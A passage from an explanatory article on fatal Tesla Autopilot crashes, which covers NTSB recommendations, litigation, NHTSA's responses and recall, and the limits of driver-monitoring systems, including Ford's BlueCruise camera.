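On these assumptions, a driver who waited until the truck was in his lane would still have hit it, but at 30 to 40 mph instead of 69. A driver who reacted when the truck rolled past the stop sign would have had perhaps one more second, which was enough to stop. A driver who took 2.5 seconds to react, which is plausible in the dark, would have needed to notice the truck 4.7 seconds ahead and probably would not have stopped in time. The NTSB's wording is still accurate, since braking late or swerving is also evasive action, but Tesla's is too strong.

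Speed made a large difference. From 55 mph, the same driver would need 265 feet to stop, so he could have waited until the truck entered the lane and still stopped in time. The NTSB's probable cause did not mention Banner's speed or that TACC would hold a speed 14 mph over the limit.

### An alert or a lock

More frequent reminders to hold the wheel would have done little to help Banner. To leave him the 3.7 seconds he needed, the car had to alert him within 4 seconds of last detecting torque from his hands on the wheel. The Culver City car's software allowed 2 minutes at highway speed with no vehicle ahead, and even the 15 to 20 seconds that some owners reported after Tesla's 2018 update would have been too long. Alerts every 4 seconds would annoy drivers who were holding the wheel too lightly for the sensor to detect. A camera tracking his eyes might have detected his inattention sooner,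 but only if he was looking away, and with about a second to spare.

A restriction by road type would have taken effect earlier. Sumwalt noted in a 2021 letter that Level 2 systems can already determine a car's location and the type of road it is on. If Tesla had used this to block Autosteer on US 441, Banner could not have turned it on 9.9 seconds before impact. TACC might still have held the car at 69 mph, and the truck would still have pulled out. But Banner would have had to steer, and it is hard to keep a car in its lane at that speed for 10 seconds without looking at the road. Even then, he might not have braked in time. The same restriction would not have changed the Culver City crash, because Tesla considered that freeway suitable for Autosteer.

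### The family's lawsuit

Banner's estate sued Tesla for negligence and strict liability (liability for a defective product without proof of carelessness). It then asked to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. In November 2023, Palm Beach County judge Reid Scott allowed this, finding "reasonable evidence" that Musk and other managers knew Autopilot was defective and still let people drive the cars, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence that Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023).

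Scott's reasons overlapped with the NTSB's. He held that Tesla had known about the danger of cross traffic but had not changed its technology, had warned drivers inadequately and had misrepresented the system in its advertising. He also cited Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to limited-access highways and its use of steering torque instead of a camera to detect inattention. The estate had presented evidence of eight similar crashes and an expert, Mary Cummings, who testified that Tesla had caused the death in as many as twenty ways.

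Tesla appealed, and a Florida appeal court reversed the order on February 26, 2025. WUWF's *Court shields Tesla from punitive damages* (2025) reported that all three judges on the panel agreed. Florida allows punitive damages for negligence only if the conduct would support a manslaughter conviction, so gross negligence in the ordinary sense is not enough. Kuntz wrote that the evidence did not show that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its features were "likely to cause death or great bodily injury". Tesla had warned drivers repeatedly, as was industry practice, and the court would not hold it liable for failing to provide technology that it had not advertised and that did not exist.

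The court also relied on Autopilot having "complied with all industry and regulatory standards". That is weak evidence of safety, because NHTSA had set no performance standard for partial automation. The NTSB had listed NHTSA's inaction among the contributing factors in Banner's death, and in court the lack of a stricter rule helped Tesla. The court did not separately address Scott's points about road type and cameras, although the NTSB had reported by 2017 that Tesla's software already used map data to classify roads and that Cadillac had a camera to monitor drivers.

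Even so, the ruling does not contradict the NTSB. The Board investigated what caused the crash and what might have prevented it, so it did not matter what Tesla's managers knew or whether a crash was likely on any given trip. The appeal court had to decide whether Tesla's conduct was close to criminal. A design can contribute to a death without being likely to cause one on any given trip, and Tesla had told reporters in 2019 that its customers had driven more than a billion miles on Autopilot. The judges could have accepted the NTSB's entire finding of probable cause and still reversed. They did not decide whether Autopilot was defective or whether it had caused the crash.

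The claims for ordinary damages remained, so a jury could still have considered those questions, but Tesla settled first. The family had already settled with the truck driver. Claims Journal reported that a court filing of July 7, 2025, disclosed Tesla's settlement but not its terms. Weeks later, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a death in a different 2019 Autopilot crash and awarded $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog (2025). The trial judge has since refused to set that verdict aside, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla’s posttrial motions* (2026).

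## Should the car or the driver enforce Autopilot's limits?

On November 20, 2019, almost nine months after Banner's death, Sumwalt testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. The hearing was about self-driving cars, and much of his testimony dealt with an Uber test vehicle that had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. But he told the senators that the partial automation already on sale should be "of equal and more immediate concern".

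### Sumwalt's argument

Sumwalt said that people "do not perform well on tasks requiring passive vigilance", and that drivers often stop paying attention while the automation is running, sometimes for long periods. He also called an attentive driver "an integral system element" of partial automation. If both are true, a carmaker that relies on a warning in the manual to keep drivers attentive has not designed part of its system.

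Sumwalt called steering torque a "misleading" measure of driver engagement, in line with the Board's view after Williston. The type of road is easier to check than engagement, since he said Level 2 systems can already identify it and determine whether it suits them. The software can therefore enforce that limit even when the driver has forgotten it or never knew it.

Tesla's software had classed the Williston highway as a "preferred" road, so a lock restricting Autopilot to preferred roads would still have let Joshua Brown use it there. To prevent that, Tesla would have needed to separate limited-access highways from other divided roads.

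Sumwalt also criticized NHTSA, which had told the Board it would act if it found a trend of safety defects, or incidents in which a system "did not perform as designed". He called this "reactive, rather than proactive" position "misguided". Autopilot had performed as designed at Williston, so a regulator that waited for malfunctions could miss the problem the Board had identified there.

Sumwalt returned to the subject in February 2020, when the Board met to consider the Mountain View crash. Autopilot had steered Walter Huang's car out of its lane, and the car hit a barrier at about 71 mph. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, Huang did not respond, probably because he was playing a game on his phone and relied too much on the system. The Board listed the car's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" as a contributing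 factor.

The Associated Press reported that Sumwalt told owners of cars with partial automation that "you do not own a self-driving car" and that they could not read, text or play video games at the wheel. By his own argument, such warnings have limited effect. He also said that regulators had ignored the Board's earlier recommendations and that, of the six carmakers the Board had written to in 2017, only Tesla had failed to respond. At the same meeting, Robert Molloy, the NTSB's director of highway safety, also called NHTSA's approach "misguided".

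### Tesla's reply

Tesla responded to the NTSB about road restrictions during the Mountain View investigation, saying that operational design limits do not apply to Level 2 systems such as Autopilot because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment".

This position has some merit. A driver can see standing water, low sun or a badly marked detour that a map does not show. Ordinary cruise control works on any road, and nobody expects it to limit where it can be used. Tesla is also not the only carmaker that leaves the choice of road to the driver. Ford's BlueCruise has a mode that requires hands on the wheel, as Autopilot does, and drivers can use it on most roads with suitable lane markings.

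But Tesla had published the conditions it designed Autopilot for, and it already enforced some of them by capping speed and requiring seat belts. Sumwalt also pointed out in a letter to NHTSA (NTSB, 2021) that SAE's guidance treats the operational design domain of a Level 2 system as limited. Both Brown and Banner used Autopilot on roads that Tesla had warned against. Tesla explained in its reply who was responsible for that choice, but the Board wanted to prevent it.

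The other five manufacturers responded to both recommendations by describing steps they were taking. By February 2021, the NTSB had classed their responses as acceptable and Tesla's as unacceptable. The five responses are good evidence that companies selling the same kind of system thought the recommendations applied to them. They are weaker evidence about safety, because Sumwalt did not tell the Senate what the steps were, and an acceptable response can be a plan the company has not yet carried out.

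A federal appeals court is considering a related question in Tesla's challenge to the Miami verdict. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the case concerns Naibel Benavides Leon, who died in Key Largo, Florida, when a driver using Autopilot went through an intersection at about 62 mph while looking for his dropped phone. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, has urged the court to reject a "duty to adopt non-standard automotive features".

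### NHTSA's reply

NHTSA answered Sumwalt in a letter dated June 22, 2020. It had considered how to verify that carmakers limit Level 2 systems to suitable conditions, NHTSA (2020) wrote, and had found the goal "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical" and unlikely to change the technology on offer. It gave several reasons:

- The conditions include speed, road type, weather, light and traffic, and a Level 2 system relies on an attentive driver to manage them.
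- Systems differ widely in their functions and safeguards, and manufacturers can change them after sale with software updates.
- US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be objective and practicable. Writing one standard to fit every system would be "extraordinarily challenging, if not impossible".
- If a system works only on mapped roads, testers cannot safely try its other limits on a closed track.

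After the Mountain View crash, the Board had also asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limits and foreseeable misuse posed an unreasonable risk. NHTSA replied that it had "not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot is warranted" and asked the Board to close both recommendations.

Some of these objections are sound. There is no agreed measure of how much rain is too much, and a test that suits one car may not suit another. Another problem, which the letter does not raise, is that a rule holding each company to its own stated limits would reward a company for stating none, or for declaring that its system is designed for every road.

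But the Board had asked for a way to verify safeguards, and that doesn't require a single performance test covering every condition. The condition that mattered in Williston and Delray Beach was the type of road. An inspector could check whether the car enforces that limit by driving onto a highway with driveways and trying to turn on Autosteer. Test tracks are also a manageable problem, since a manufacturer could give inspectors software without the map restriction. NHTSA showed that a complete method would be hard to develop, but it did not explain why it could not start with road type.

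NHTSA's refusal to open a defect investigation was harder to defend. In his February 2021 letter, Sumwalt quoted the agency's own 2016 enforcement guidance. Under that guidance, a system that lets drivers give up control but does not adequately allow for foreseeable inattention "may be an unreasonable risk to safety", and the purpose of analyzing such risks is to prevent serious injuries before they occur. Sumwalt wrote that NHTSA's approach instead "relies on waiting for problems to occur", and that its investigation after Williston had not thoroughly examined how far drivers misused Autopilot or how well the car kept them engaged.

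Tesla had begun releasing a test version of its "full self-driving" software to customers, and Sumwalt also objected that the company was trying it out on public roads with little oversight. He left the Board less than five months later.

### The investigation and the recall

NHTSA opened a defect investigation in August 2021, 14 months after telling Sumwalt that it saw no need for one. Krisher (2021), in *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*, reported that the investigation covered 765,000 cars and began with 12 crashes in which Teslas had hit parked police and fire vehicles, as in Culver City. The crashes had injured at least 17 people and killed one.

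Sumwalt's successor, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Musk on October 25, 2021. According to InsideEVs, she was "deeply concerned" that Tesla had not responded to the 2017 recommendations. Krisher reported that she also objected to Tesla expanding its Full Self-Driving tests "without first addressing the very design shortcomings" that had allowed three fatal crashes. Tesla had already given investigators its view of road restrictions, so she probably meant that it had never formally answered the Board.

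NHTSA eventually agreed with much of the Board's view. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, it concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" did not suit Autopilot's "permissive operating capabilities". It said the mismatch created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

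By then Tesla had recalled 2,031,220 cars, almost every one it had sold with Autopilot in the United States. Tesla wrote in its filing of December 12, 2023, that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update. Teslarati reported that it added checks on the driver when Autosteer was in use outside controlled-access highways or approaching traffic controls, and that it could suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention.

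The update therefore made the car respond to the type of road, although Tesla had told the NTSB that such limits did not apply. The Board had asked for a restriction on use, but the update only increased supervision of the driver, who could still use Autosteer on a road like US 441.

By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8 percent, had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is less clear whether the update worked. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy on the same day it closed its investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists the reasons, including 20 crashes after the update and worrying results from the agency's preliminary tests. Part of the remedy also required the owner to opt in, and the driver could easily reverse it.

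The 20 crashes are the weakest of these reasons. More than 1.8 million cars had the update by that spring, and without knowing how far they had driven on Autopilot, we can't tell whether crashes became more or less frequent. The tests are stronger evidence. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when the camera was obscured, NHTSA found no difference between updated and older software in when the warnings began. This was presumably the camera facing the driver, and if so, covering it was enough to undo any improvement in the timing.

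There is no public sign that NHTSA had closed the inquiry by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it.

This history supports part of NHTSA's case for relying on its power over defects. The recall changed two million cars, which six years of recommendations had not done. But Sumwalt was right about the timing, because NHTSA acted only after a series of deaths, even though the Board had described both weaknesses in September 2017.

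### Does a camera solve the problem?

If torque is a poor measure of attention, a camera that follows the driver's eyes should be a better one. The two fatal Ford crashes of early 2024 are a hard test of that idea, because both cars were running BlueCruise in hands-free mode with a camera on the steering column.

In her *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* at the Board's March 2026 meeting, Homendy connected the crashes to the earlier ones in Williston, Culver City, Mountain View and Delray Beach, and said that overreliance on automation had played a role in all the earlier crashes. Her own Subaru can center itself in its lane, but she does not use the feature because "I will get distracted."

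In the last 5 seconds before the crash in San Antonio, Texas, the driver looked at the car's central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 second, according to the NTSB's 2026 report. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system warned drivers only after they had looked away continuously for 5 seconds. Each glance at the road restarted the count, so the system treated him as attentive although he had spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen.

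He had also received two warnings for longer looks away, at 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. He was traveling at about 75 mph and was nearly 900 feet from the stopped car when the second warning came. The camera had correctly detected his distraction, but the alert did not keep his eyes on the road.

Euro NCAP sets a stricter test for cars seeking its top rating. The system must warn a driver who looks away for more than 3 seconds at a time, or for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds. A system built to that standard might have warned him again, depending on whether he had looked at the road for 2 full seconds between glances away.

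After the Philadelphia crash, investigators found a different weakness in the camera, which could mistake looking at a phone for looking through the windshield. The driver appeared to be looking through the windshield for the last 5 seconds, but an image from 2 seconds before impact showed her holding a rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had a man sit in the same posture in a similar car and look at a phone held there, the system consistently recorded his gaze as directed at the windshield. The crash cannot show what better monitoring alone would have achieved, because the driver was impaired by alcohol, possibly along with cannabis, and was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The phone test shows the camera's weakness without those complications.

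The NTSB still considered Ford's combination of gaze and torque monitoring an improvement on torque alone. It also praised Ford for restricting hands-free BlueCruise to approved limited-access highways, a safeguard that does not depend on the driver's compliance. That restriction could not have prevented either crash, because both happened on interstates that Ford had approved.

The Board now wants carmakers to do more than detect inattention. It cited research in which drivers stayed more engaged when they shared the steering with the automation and the car held its lane less precisely, though this benefit applies only to systems that require hands on the wheel. The Board also cited an IIHS comparison of Nissan and BMW models, which found that partial automation did not lower crash rates any further than crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking already had. The comparison did not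 include Teslas, but it weakens the general argument that the benefits of these systems make up for the inattention they encourage.

### Where the recommendations stand

The Board has changed its approach to driver monitoring since Sumwalt left, but Tesla and NHTSA have still not met its main 2017 requests, according to the latest published classifications.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Latest published status |
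|---|---|---|
| H-17-41, limit use to suitable conditions | Tesla and five others | February 2021: open, with only Tesla's response unacceptable |
| H-17-42, sense engagement better | Tesla and five others | March 2026: open, acceptable for five companies and unacceptable for one, which was Tesla in 2021 |
| H-17-38, verify limits on use | NHTSA | February 2021: open, unacceptable response |
| H-20-2, evaluate Autopilot for defects | NHTSA | February 2021: open, initial response received |
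| H-20-3 and H-20-4, set and require driver-monitoring standards | NHTSA | March 2026: closed and superseded |
| H-26-4, require monitoring that catches repeated short glances and phone use | NHTSA | Issued March 2026 |

In its 2026 report, the Board closed six older recommendations, but not H-17-38 or H-20-2, the two that NHTSA had asked it to close in 2020.

The NTSB replaced H-20-3 and H-20-4 partly because the original plan, for NHTSA to develop the standards with SAE International, had failed. NHTSA told NTSB investigators in July 2025 that SAE had shown little interest and that NHTSA had the expertise to write the standards alone. NHTSA presented early results of its research that November. The European Union has required systems that track a driver's gaze and warn of distraction on new models since 2024, and it extended the requirement to all new vehicles from July 2026.
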